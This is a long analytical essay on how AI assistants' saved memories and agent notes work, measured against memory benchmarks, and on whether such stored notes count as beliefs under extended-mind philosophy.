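ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember earlier conversations by saving text outside the network and loading it into the context of later ones. Some of this text is separate notes, and some is a running summary of many conversations. A program can delete one note without changing the others. Removing a fact from a summary requires rewriting the summary, which may change other parts of it.

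### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save

In 2024, ChatGPT kept only a list of saved memories, which were details that the user had asked it to remember or that it had picked out as useful. OpenAI then added "dreaming", which it describes as a background process that combines information from many conversations into one overall memory. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported in June that a new system built on dreaming was reaching paying users in the United States, with free users to follow. One aim is to keep memories current. If a user plans a birthday party for next Saturday, the memory should change on Sunday, even if nobody mentions the party again.

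According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, some users can still switch back to the list. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a high-level summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit things ChatGPT can use.

Anthropic's Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours and supply the summary to each new conversation. Claude now saves short files during the chat, one for each topic, as explained in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can read, edit or delete each file, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Users edit a topic by describing the change they want, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Paying users can also ask Claude to search old chats, and these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls.

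Gemini combines both approaches, keeping facts and instructions that users ask it to save and drawing "personalised insights" from past chats. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page, launched in November, that sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work and relationships. Users can edit the page and see a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. In October, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that Google was also building a separate list of the text and images that users have asked Gemini to remember.

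| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate notes | Saved memories, in the older system | Short files, one per topic | Facts and instructions the user asks it to save |
| Summary of past chats | Continually updated | Only in the older system | Insights from chats, shown on a summary page |
| If the user deletes the original chat | A saved memory stays | The topic file stays | Gemini stops using that chat, but saved instructions stay |

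People other than the user can also have some access. A parent can manage the memory settings of a linked teenager's ChatGPT account. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the owners of a company account can't view or edit an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that human reviewers read some chats after Google disconnects them from the user's account.

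Users can also move these memories between networks. Google's *Make the switch* describes how a user can ask another assistant for a summary of what it remembers, then paste the summary into Gemini. Two networks with entirely different weights can then use the same sentence about the user's sister. That sentence is the kind of common feature that Ramsey and colleagues found missing from Networks A and B.

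### One fact from conversation to answer

Suppose a user whose notes include "The user lives in London" tells an assistant, "I've moved to Oslo." A week later, in a new conversation, the user asks where to buy a winter coat. In a system with separate notes, the fact might reach the answer like this:

1. Conversation: The sentence about Oslo is in the context, where the model can use it directly.
2. Note: The model decides that the fact is worth keeping and saves "The user has moved to Oslo", ideally in place of the note about London.
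3. Selection: When the new conversation begins, the program loads all the notes or searches for relevant ones. The question about coats doesn't mention Oslo or moving, so the search has to recognise that the user's location matters for shopping.
4. Prompt: The program adds the note to the context, along with the question.
5. Answer: The model recommends shops in Oslo.

If the model recommends shops in London, any of the steps after the first may have failed. The assistant may never have saved the note, or it may have kept both notes and selected the wrong one. The model may also have received the right note and not used it.

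A user can check the second step by reading the saved notes, but the later steps are harder. ChatGPT sometimes lists the memories and chats that contributed to a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, says that Gemini may show the label "Your saved info" by mistake. These lists and labels are weaker evidence than a program's own log of what it retrieved.

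### Agents that manage their own notes

Agents, which work on long tasks with little supervision, often keep their memories in ordinary files. A person usually writes an instruction file, which the program loads at the start of each session. For a programming agent, this file might explain how to test its code. The agent can also write notes about what it has tried and what remains to be done. A memory tool gives the model commands to read, create, change and delete such files. Gemini, for example, can save text files on a remote computer while working on a task, and these may include information from the user's connected apps.

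MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the context like a computer's working memory and an outside store like its disk. The model can rewrite a small block of notes within the context. When the context is nearly full, the program warns the model so that it can save what it may need later. The program moves older messages to the outside store and leaves a summary of them in the context. The model can later search the store and bring text back. Like the Smallville agents' reflections, the summary can preserve a conclusion after the fact it was based on has left the context.

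### Recall, updates, contradictions and missing facts

LongMemEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a system can answer questions about a long chat history. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the history is usually about 115,000 tokens long, and the questions test five abilities: finding a stated fact, combining facts from several conversations, reasoning about time, using updated facts, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. In a larger version, each test has about 500 conversations and 1.5 million tokens, according to *DeferMem* (2026). BEAM, another benchmark, has histories of up to 10 million tokens and also tests how systems handle contradictory statements.

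*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports scores for three memory systems on a 100,000-token version of BEAM. All three used GPT-4.1-mini, and another model judged the answers. The examples here are invented.

| Ability | Example | MemoryOS | LightMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | Which city did the user move to? | 36.4 | 50.8 | 58.4 |
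| Using an updated fact | Where does the user live now? | 40.9 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| Handling a contradiction | The user has said both "I own a car" and "I've never owned a car" | 10.5 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Declining to answer | What is the user's shoe size, which nobody mentioned? | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The systems were much better at finding facts than at recognising that a fact was missing. This may be because a search usually returns something, and the model treats the closest note as the answer, as happened in Raeesi and Roed's deletion tests. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

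Keeping notes separate may partly explain the low scores on contradictions. A program can add "The user lives in Oslo" without checking the note that says "The user lives in London", so a store can easily contain both. To detect the conflict, the system has to compare the two notes, which may never appear in the context together. People can also have contradictory beliefs without noticing, but most would not believe two different things about where they live and answer with whichever they recalled first.

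Some newer tests measure what an agent does instead of what it answers. In the harder part of the test from *When Does Memory Help?*, an agent succeeds only if it acts on the latest value of a fact. An agent that could say where the user lives but sent the coat to London would fail. Since beliefs guide action as well as speech, this is a better test of whether a note works like a belief. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents, with 451 questions about websites they have used, including how those sites change over time.

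Functional discreteness requires that a system can change one memory without disturbing the others, but LongMemEval and BEAM do not score this ability. A system could correctly replace London with Oslo but lose the name of the user's sister while rewriting its summary. To detect this, a test would have to ask the same questions about unrelated memories before and after each update.

### An agent with a written belief state

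*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) aims to give an agent a record of how things are now, rather than a better record of what has happened. A history might record that a microwave was closed, then open, then closed again, and the agent would have to work out the microwave's current state each time it needed to know.

They start from a standard definition in decision theory, where an agent's belief state is

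b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t).

A belief state gives the probability that the world is in each state s at time t, given the agent's history h_t of actions and observations. If a microwave may be open or closed and a mug may be inside or outside it, there are four possible states, and the belief state gives each a probability. The definition doesn't require a separate item for the proposition that the microwave is open, because that probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two states in which it is open.

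Luo and colleagues' system, called PoS, uses a written record instead:

B_t = (W_t, G, Δ_t^E, Δ_t^A).

W_t describes the relevant parts of the world as a set of entities, their states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has a source and a level of confidence. G is the goal, Δ_t^E lists what the agent still has to find out, and Δ_t^A lists what it still has to do. At each step, PoS does the following:

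1. It chooses one item from these lists to work on, and selects an action on the basis of the current record.
2. After seeing the result, it drafts a new version of the record.
3. A component called the Belief Sentinel checks the new and changed entries. It looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that contradict the evidence.
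4. The agent considers these objections, revises the draft and adopts it.

PoS also checks whether the agent has got stuck. For each of the two lists, it calculates P, the share of items that have stayed unresolved throughout a recent series of steps. S is the share of those steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the agent has returned to the same state. The agent's score is

H = 1 − P × max(S, R),

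using whichever list gives the lower result. If three of four tasks have stayed undone, 80 per cent of steps made no progress and few states recurred, the score is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. When the score falls too low, PoS restricts the agent's next action, for example by ruling out a move that it keeps repeating.

Luo and colleagues compared PoS with an agent that received its full history and with four other ways of managing context. These are the percentages of tasks completed or problems correctly diagnosed with the model Qwen3.7-Plus:

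| Benchmark | Full history | Best of the four other methods | PoS | PoS without consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| LOCA-Bench (tasks with long contexts) | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| RCA-100 (software failures) | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

PoS also came first on all four benchmarks with two other models, though some gains were small. With GLM-5.3, for example, it raised the ALFWorld score from 93.3 to 97.0 per cent. Without the consistency checks, the agent did barely better on LOCA-Bench than with its full history, so writing beliefs down was not enough by itself.

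On RCA-100, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the agent with the full history, mostly to write and check its record. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the form of the record.

The record has separate, readable entries, and the agent chooses its actions from the record instead of the full history, so there is better reason to think these entries guide action than there is for most notes. But the agent receives the entries together, so identifying which one led to a decision is as hard as it is for sentences in a prompt. Luo and colleagues removed whole components of their system, not individual entries, so their results don't show that one entry can be changed without affecting the rest of the agent's behaviour.

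### Deleting a memory

Suppose the user now wants the assistant to forget about Oslo. In ChatGPT, deleting the saved memory doesn't remove the chat in which the user mentioned the move, and the memory can remain even if the user deletes that chat. OpenAI tells users to delete both and to remove the information from anywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. It adds that the changes may not take effect immediately.

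Google similarly advises users who want to remove a fact that came from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete the chats containing the fact, because Gemini may still find it in whichever source remains. In Claude's older system, deleting a conversation removed it from the summary within 24 hours. In the current system, the separate topic files are easier to delete individually, but they remain until the user deletes them, even if the conversation they came from has been deleted.

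Some stored copies matter more for privacy than for memory. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years. Neither company describes these copies as a source for personalised answers. However, both may train their models on chats, depending on the user's settings, and OpenAI may also train on remembered information. No delete button would remove a fact that got into the weights this way, although a single mention of a move to Oslo would probably have little effect on them.

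ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. A user who tested the option by asking about Oslo might wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

Deleting a fact from an assistant's memory can leave a trace of it. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the fact appeared in the memory summary in English. When Ellis told Gemini to remove it, Gemini could no longer say how many cats Ellis had, but it remembered that Ellis had changed something about cats in the summary.

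Notes that the assistant has inferred from a fact are harder to delete. After learning about Oslo, it might have saved "The user wants prices in Norwegian kroner" and "The user is looking for a flat near the Munch Museum". Neither note contains the word "Oslo", so a search for that word would miss them, but a model could easily work out the city from them. The deletion would then have failed for the user who wanted the assistant to forget.

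## Is a stored note a standing belief before it is read?

Between conversations, the note "The user has moved to Oslo" sits on a disk and no network reads it. It could still be a belief, since a person's belief that kangaroos are marsupials is also idle nearly all the time. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, in which a man with a failing memory stores information in a paper notebook.

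### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), imagined two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga.

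Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin in but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the difference between the two men's beliefs isn't in their heads. Such twins are common among AI assistants. An assistant running on the same weights can recommend different shops to two users because one user's file lists Oslo and the other's lists Lima.

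Clark and Chalmers don't count every written record as a belief. They list four features of Otto's case:

1. When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition arguable, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, uses only the first three conditions. Under these, a book in someone's home library doesn't count, and neither does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what it returns.

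### Constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement

If a program loads every saved note at the start of each conversation, the model always has the note about Oslo in its context. The same is true of an agent's instruction file. If the model has to decide whether to search, it is less certain to use the note every time. Clark and Chalmers suggest that someone who sometimes answers "I don't know" without checking a diary has a weaker claim to believe what is written in it.

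In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) ran an experiment relevant to the first two conditions. A user planning a trip stated five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. The agent's context held only the last four messages, so it no longer included the requirements. Without notes, four GPT-5 models recalled none of them. With tools for saving and searching notes, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average.

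The store kept all 244 notes the agents wrote, but each agent searched it only once per run and received at most eight notes, several of which often repeated the same requirement. In all twenty runs, the agent's answer contained exactly the requirements that the search returned. When a program blocked duplicate notes, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. In a later repeat, one small model sometimes saved the facts and never searched for them.

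So access was easy for some notes and impossible for others, although all of them were in the same store. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has an unusually slow connection to the rest of her mind, and say that she still believes what she can retrieve. They would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results. An agent that searches once and misses a requirement has worse access than Lucy, because it gives an incomplete list without trying again.

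The condition of automatic endorsement is easier to meet, and the agents did repeat every requirement they retrieved. But an agent may need to be more cautious about its own working file. Suppose a programming agent reads "All tests pass" in its file and reruns the tests before relying on the note, because the code may have changed. This is good practice, but the agent is treating the note as evidence to check, so the note works less like a belief than Otto's entry does.

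### Who endorsed the note?

Past endorsement means different things depending on who wrote the note.

When the model writes the note, saving it is the most obvious act to count as endorsement. Nobody knows whether a model does anything consciously, so a more practical test is whether the model was treating the sentence as true when it saved it. It probably was if it had already recommended shops in Oslo, but it may not have been if it was only following an instruction to record whatever the user said. The company may also have replaced the model since then, so that the network reading the note is not the one that endorsed it.

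When a user edits the file directly, the user presumably endorses the new note, but the model hasn't accepted it. It is as if a friend had written in Otto's notebook while he slept. The model can accept the note only when it first reads it, so until then the note isn't a belief by the fourth condition.

An automatic summarizer may write a sentence that never appeared in any conversation. For example, it might infer from questions about kroner and flats near the Munch Museum that the user lives in Oslo, though the model that talks to the user has never processed that conclusion. Something similar may happen in people. Clark says that people's memories reorganise and merge while they aren't using them. Even if someone never consciously approved the result, we don't usually deny that they believe it.

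This comparison is a good reason to drop the fourth condition. But without that condition, a note that an attacker planted would also be a belief of the assistant, provided the assistant would use and trust it. I see no contradiction in this for people, who can believe false memories, but it would make the source of a note irrelevant to whether the system believes it.

### Does Otto believe only that the notebook has the address?

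The most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he looks it up. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that we could describe Inga in the same way: she believed that the address was in her memory, and she then retrieved it. Nobody explains Inga's walk like this, because she just uses her memory without forming beliefs about it. Clark thinks Otto is so used to his notebook that he also uses it without forming beliefs about it.

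Clark's reply fits an assistant whose program loads all its notes automatically even better than it fits Otto, because the note is in the context before the model begins its answer. The objection is stronger against an agent that has to call a search tool. Before searching, such an agent may write "I should check my notes for the user's city", which puts in writing the attitude that the objection attributes to Otto.

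### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that a thing doesn't become part of someone's thinking just by interacting closely with a thinker. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Clark agrees that a notebook by itself doesn't think, but points out that a single neuron doesn't either. He claims that the notebook functions as memory within the larger system that includes Otto. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against this objection.

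In an earlier paper that Clark discusses, Adams and Aizawa add that written words have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that someone can reason with an imagined Venn diagram, whose overlapping circles also get their meaning from convention. At most, he argues, stored symbols have to be linked to states with meaning of their own, and Otto makes that link by reading. This reply is harder to apply to a language model because it requires the network's own states to have such meaning, which is easier to grant for Otto's brain than for a network trained on other people's text.

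Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), argues that something external isn't part of cognition just because cognition depends on it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy isn't part of the invasion. Rupert contrasts extended cognition with the more modest hypothesis of embedded cognition, according to which thinkers rely heavily on external props that aren't part of their cognition. If both hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, he prefers embedded cognition because it requires less revision of existing theory.

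"The agent believed that the user was vegetarian but failed to recall it" and "The agent had a note that it failed to retrieve" seem to explain a language model's behavior equally well, since both predict the same incomplete list. No deletion test could distinguish them, so the choice depends on what we want the word "belief" to refer to.

### The details of human memory

Rupert also objects that notebooks lack the detailed properties of human memory. Adams and Aizawa note, for example, that people remember the first and last items of a list best and group items into larger chunks. A notebook preserves every item on a list equally well.

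Clark accepts these differences but denies that they matter. If Otto had witnessed a car accident, an experimenter could plant a false memory of the car's colour in his brain but not in his notebook. Whichever colour he retrieved would still guide his answers in the same way. For Clark, it is enough that Otto typically trusts the information and that it guides his reasoning and choices in roughly the usual ways. A stricter test, he argues, would deny standing beliefs to an alien whose recall was slightly faster than ours or less prone to damage.

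Some of these differences from human memory are smaller for assistants than for Otto. A summarizer rewrites stored memories while they are not in use, and models often miss facts in the middle of a long context, much as people forget the middle items of a list. But these resemblances are loose, and the mechanisms are very different. If beliefs required memory that worked like ours in detail, language models would probably have none, whether their information was stored in the weights or in notes on a disk.

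### Are any standing beliefs part of the mind?

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts that the entries in Otto's notebook are on a par with standing beliefs in his brain. But she finds it implausible that a notebook is part of Otto's mind, so she concludes that standing beliefs aren't strictly part of anyone's mind either. In her view, only occurrent states are, such as a thought that someone is having now.

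Gertler argues that the notebook affects where Otto walks only by giving him an occurrent belief about the address. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. Once we fix a person's occurrent states, the stored entry makes no further difference to behaviour. Likewise, once we fix everything in a model's context, the notes still on the disk don't affect the next token.

Another argument is about sharing. Suppose that Otto and his twin brother Ingo keep one notebook and trust each other's entries. If the entries are beliefs, the brothers share a single belief about the museum, rather than two matching ones, and neither has special access to it. This would be strange for people, but it is routine for software, where two conversations can load the same note at the same time. Clark doubts that beliefs have to be private even in people, because someone's memories would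 still belong to them if scientists found a way to tap into them.

Gertler also imagines Elsa, whose thoughts a demon controls. The demon is always available, Elsa accepts whatever it makes her think, and she once agreed to give it control. The demon seems to meet all four conditions, yet Elsa would surely describe it as something outside her mind. The case shows that trust and availability can be present when someone is being controlled, as well as when she is remembering. But the demon may only cause Elsa's thoughts, rather than store anything for her as a notebook does.

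Clark and Chalmers object that a view like Gertler's shrinks the self to a bundle of passing states. Gertler replies that cars can form a unified group because one factory made them, although the factory isn't one of the cars. Passing thoughts can likewise belong together because one lasting organism produced them.

If Gertler is right, the note about Oslo isn't strictly a mental state before the model reads it, and neither is a person's belief that kangaroos are marsupials while they are thinking about something else. Gertler's argument therefore gives no reason to rank storage in a brain above storage in a file.

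### One channel for notes and everything else

Another objection to Otto's case is that he has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga does not have to look anything up. Clark replies that if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading the notebook moves information around inside that system. A model's case differs from both because the user's message, a web page and a saved note all reach it in the same way, as tokens in its context. The model has no other, more private way to recall where the user lives, unless its weights store that fact.

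The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that notebooks, unlike brains, are in a public space where others can tamper with them, so we have to guard against deception when we use them. Clark answers that the notebook's status depends on how guarded Otto actually is. If someone started altering his notebook and he began to double-check it, it would stop being part of his mind. By this standard, a saved note counts as memory only if the model trusts it more readily than it trusts a stranger's web page. Since both reach the model through the same channel and a web page can copy any ordinary label, the difference in trust has to come from training or from a marker that outsiders can't reproduce.

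Otto also knows that he has a notebook and checks it before saying that he doesn't know something. A model may have no sign that a relevant note exists. If the program doesn't retrieve the note and the model doesn't search for it, the note has no effect on what the model does.

### Fast stores and skipped checks

Khan and Lipizzi turn the comparison with Otto into an engineering standard. They read constant use and direct availability partly as demands on speed, since an agent can't consult a slow store at every step. If memory may take up a share β of the total time, each reasoning step takes r seconds and each lookup takes c seconds, the agent can afford

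f = β/(1 − β) × r/c

lookups per step. With β at 10 per cent and one-second steps, a store inside the agent's own program allows about 953 lookups per step. A typical cloud service allows 0.36, or about one lookup every three steps.

Khan and Lipizzi tested how the speed of a store's replies affects an agent, using two small GPT-5 models. The agent sorted 24 security alerts in four batches. Half the alerts were reworded repeats, and the agent could see only its last four exchanges. Whenever it chose to investigate an alert, a program checked a store of past investigations and blocked repeats. The checks could take at most 100 milliseconds per batch, after which the program skipped them. Khan and Lipizzi then delayed the store's replies without changing its contents.

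| Added delay per lookup | Average lookups that fitted | Repeats investigated, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

The store would have given the right answer every time, so the extra mistakes came entirely from checks that didn't happen. This is clear causal evidence that a record must be consulted to guide action, though the time limit more or less guarantees the pattern. A simpler method that loaded the store's contents into the context once per batch let through only 0.4 to 0.6 repeats.

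Speed matters less for standing beliefs than for working memory, the small store that a thinker uses from moment to moment. People can take several seconds to recall a name they have known for years. Khan and Lipizzi class Otto's notebook as long-term memory because turning to a page is slower than a step of thought. They also say that speed only makes a store eligible to be part of an agent's mind, and that the surrounding program must ensure that the agent consults and trusts it. In reply to Adams and Aizawa, they concede that no measurement of speed can show that a store is part of a mind. Their claim holds only for people who already define mental states by what those states do.

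### Whose belief would it be?

In the alert experiment, a program compared each alert with the store, so the model didn't have to read the records. If those records were beliefs, they could hardly have been the model's alone.

The weights are a poor candidate for the holder of this belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, judge whether the model itself has beliefs by its internal representations and its dispositions to act. The same weights serve many users, and most of their conversations never load the note about Oslo. The note gives a new disposition to the system that combines the weights with this user's file, not to the weights themselves.

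Chalmers proposes a different holder of the belief. According to the abstract on the Simons Foundation's page for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the things we talk to are "quasi-agents", best understood as virtual entities bound to conversation-based threads of memory. In the underlying paper, as quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers says a system has a quasi-belief wherever interpretationists, who judge by behaviour, would say it has a belief. The term leaves open whether the system has real beliefs, and Chalmers grants that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs.

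Chalmers settles on threads after rejecting three other candidates. He rejects the model because it is an abstract set of numbers that computes nothing until a machine runs it. He rejects a particular machine because it serves many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. He rejects a virtual instance, which is one running copy of a model spread over several machines, because a company can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end it. A thread is a series of such instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, reports Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and lasting although many machines maintain it.

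Congdon thinks threads may be less unified than this suggests. If two models alternated at every token, Congdon would expect the reply to remain coherent. Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once, which makes them look more like predictions suited to a context than lasting psychological states.

Saved notes create another difficulty for threads. A new conversation may receive the note about Oslo without the conversation in which the user mentioned the move. Under the strict definition, that new conversation is a new thread, and the note outlasts any thread that uses it. If we loosened the definition so that passing on a note was enough to continue a thread, two conversations that loaded the same note would be branches of one thread, much like Otto and Ingo with their shared notebook.

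In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) discuss characters, the person-like things that models simulate. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that characters have no minds, because several models may help simulate one character and so no single lasting thinker corresponds to it. Keeling and Street defend the possibility that a character is a real pattern in the conversation, with its own beliefs and desires, even if several models produce it. On this view, the note could help the same character reappear next week. It is less clear that the character has the belief before then, because there is no conversation for the pattern to be in.

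The larger agent, made up of the model, the file and the program that connects them, is the best candidate for holding the standing belief. It exists between conversations and remains disposed to recommend shops in Oslo if someone asks. Clark and Chalmers draw the same conclusion about Otto, whom they regard as a system made up of a man and his notebook. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher reject the charge that the argument for the extended mind confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one, but they hold that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean. One way to do this would be to find and correct contradictions among its own notes, which the memory systems tested on BEAM did badly.

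## Does a modular text store answer the argument against beliefs?

Suppose an agent made of a model, a file and a connecting program has separate written beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued for a conditional, so the agent could be a counterexample that meets the "if" clause and still has beliefs, or it could be a case the conditional doesn't cover because it does not meet that clause.

In a simple example, a prompt contains only the sentence "The hotel is closed" and a question about whether anyone slept there last night. The model answers that nobody did.

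### Which systems does the conditional cover?

Ramsey and colleagues' argument against beliefs is conditional on a model having distributed storage, having hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and being the best account of human belief and memory. The language model's weights roughly meet the first two conditions. The whole system doesn't, because the information about the hotel is in one sentence and "hotel" is an ordinary symbol. As for the third condition, the builders of such agents don't usually offer them as theories of human memory.

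Ramsey and colleagues conclude that networks like Network A contain nothing that we could identify with beliefs, so one suitable kind of state would block that conclusion. They also exempt from their argument psychological models that store beliefs as strings of symbols, and even some networks. For example, if one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, a strong connection between them might represent the proposition that dogs have fur. An agent that keeps its facts in separate notes has at least as good a claim to exemption.

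The agent therefore doesn't seem to meet the condition in the "if" clause. This doesn't refute the conditional, because, as Ramsey and colleagues point out, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. The text store would keep their conclusion from applying to the agent, but it wouldn't show a mistake in their reasoning.

### Coverage: what nobody wrote down

"The hotel is closed" doesn't by itself imply that nobody slept there. The inference also needs the following:

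- Travellers sleep in hotels, and a closed hotel normally takes no guests.
- "Closed" means shut for the season or for good, and not that the reception desk has shut for the night.
- The hotel was already closed last night.
- No owner, caretaker or burglar slept there.
- "There" in the question refers to the hotel.
- Something has to take the step from all this to the answer. Writing down a rule of inference as a further premise wouldn't help, because something would still have to apply the rule.

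None of this is in the text. The model gets most of it from its weights, and it may never represent the point about burglars. Nearly everything else a model can report is also absent from the text. For example, it can state that kangaroos are marsupials without a saved note about them. If the system's beliefs include all this, most of them have no separate vehicle, and the 1990 argument still applies to them.

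One reply is that no theory of belief posits a separate stored item for everything a person believes. Egan points out that defenders of inner sentences distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores explicitly, from derivative ones, which they treat as dispositions. She adds that they have failed to explain how a derivative belief could come to play a role in a mental process. So gaps in a store are not unique to language models, but the agent's gaps are of a different kind. Someone could derive "The hotel is not full" from the note, whereas the model's knowledge of hotels doesn't come from its notes. The model would still know that people sleep in hotels if somebody wiped the file.

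The model could also write "A closed hotel has no guests" in its reasoning before it answers, which would give the premise its own vehicle for the rest of the conversation. But the model presumably had the information before it wrote the sentence, and it would need other unwritten knowledge to understand what it had written. Limited-memory models don't help much either, because they move only specific facts into a database, and the inference about the hotel depends mostly on general knowledge.

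The coverage objection therefore refutes the claim that a text store makes all of a system's beliefs modular. Some of them could still be modular, which is all a defender needs to argue that the system has some beliefs.

### Dependence: one set of weights reads every sentence

The effect of a stored sentence depends on the weights that process it. Suppose a hostel "closes" at midnight, when the guests are in bed and the porter locks the door. A model trained on its records might conclude from the same sentence about the hotel that plenty of people slept there. If every note acts through the same weights, the notes might be stored separately and still have effects as tangled as the dispositions of Network A.

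But a representation's influence always depends on what uses it, as Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models*. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto with a compass will reliably reach their destination, while someone who lines up the same map the opposite way will reliably get lost. Ramsey and colleagues accept something similar about beliefs when they say that Clouseau needs "widely shared background beliefs" to infer that the butler is lying. If depending on a background ruled out separate effects, then nobody's beliefs would have separate effects.

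It matters more what the effect depends on. If s is a sentence, c is the rest of the context and q is a conclusion, we can measure the effect of s as

E(s) = P(q | c, s) − P(q | c).

Both probabilities depend on the weights, but the weights usually stay fixed while the agent is in use, so they can be treated as constant. A change in E(s) caused by irrelevant parts of c would be more worrying. A note about a resident caretaker should weaken the inference from the closed hotel, but a note about somebody's birthday should not. The experiments with filler text and reordered evidence found some unwanted effects of this kind.

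Knowledge stored in the weights can also interfere with the sentence's effect. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the two conflict. If the hotel were famous and the training text described it as always full, the model might not draw the conclusion. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, so this kind of interference doesn't show that premises have no effects of their own.

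The objection does expose a limit, though, because a written sentence can be a separate cause in an inference whose other premises are not separate. Suppose we ask whether the model relied on the fact that closed hotels take no guests or on the fact that their staff go home. This is Clouseau's problem again, but neither premise is written down, so the text store gives us no way to tell which one the model used.

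### Level: is the text part of the thinker?

Someone who sees a "Closed" sign on a hotel door may come to believe that the hotel is closed, but the sign isn't the belief. Text in a model's context may likewise be something the thinker reads. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related point about dictionaries, which carry information about the world without knowing anything. It holds that believing requires an internal state that is itself a state of believing. If the thinker is the network, we should look for such states in its activations, and the separateness of the sentences outside it is weak evidence about its beliefs.

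The thinker may include more than the network, however. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model to an agent's cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing but is only one part of the agent. On their account, the files are another part, and the program gives them their role by specifying how the model processes them. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives a reason not to treat the model as the whole thinker. Strictly speaking, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, and Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive.

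If only the larger system can have beliefs, a file outside the network could still be part of what has them. But belonging to a chatbot's larger system isn't enough to make the file part of the believer, because that system also includes things that have nothing to do with belief, such as a login page.

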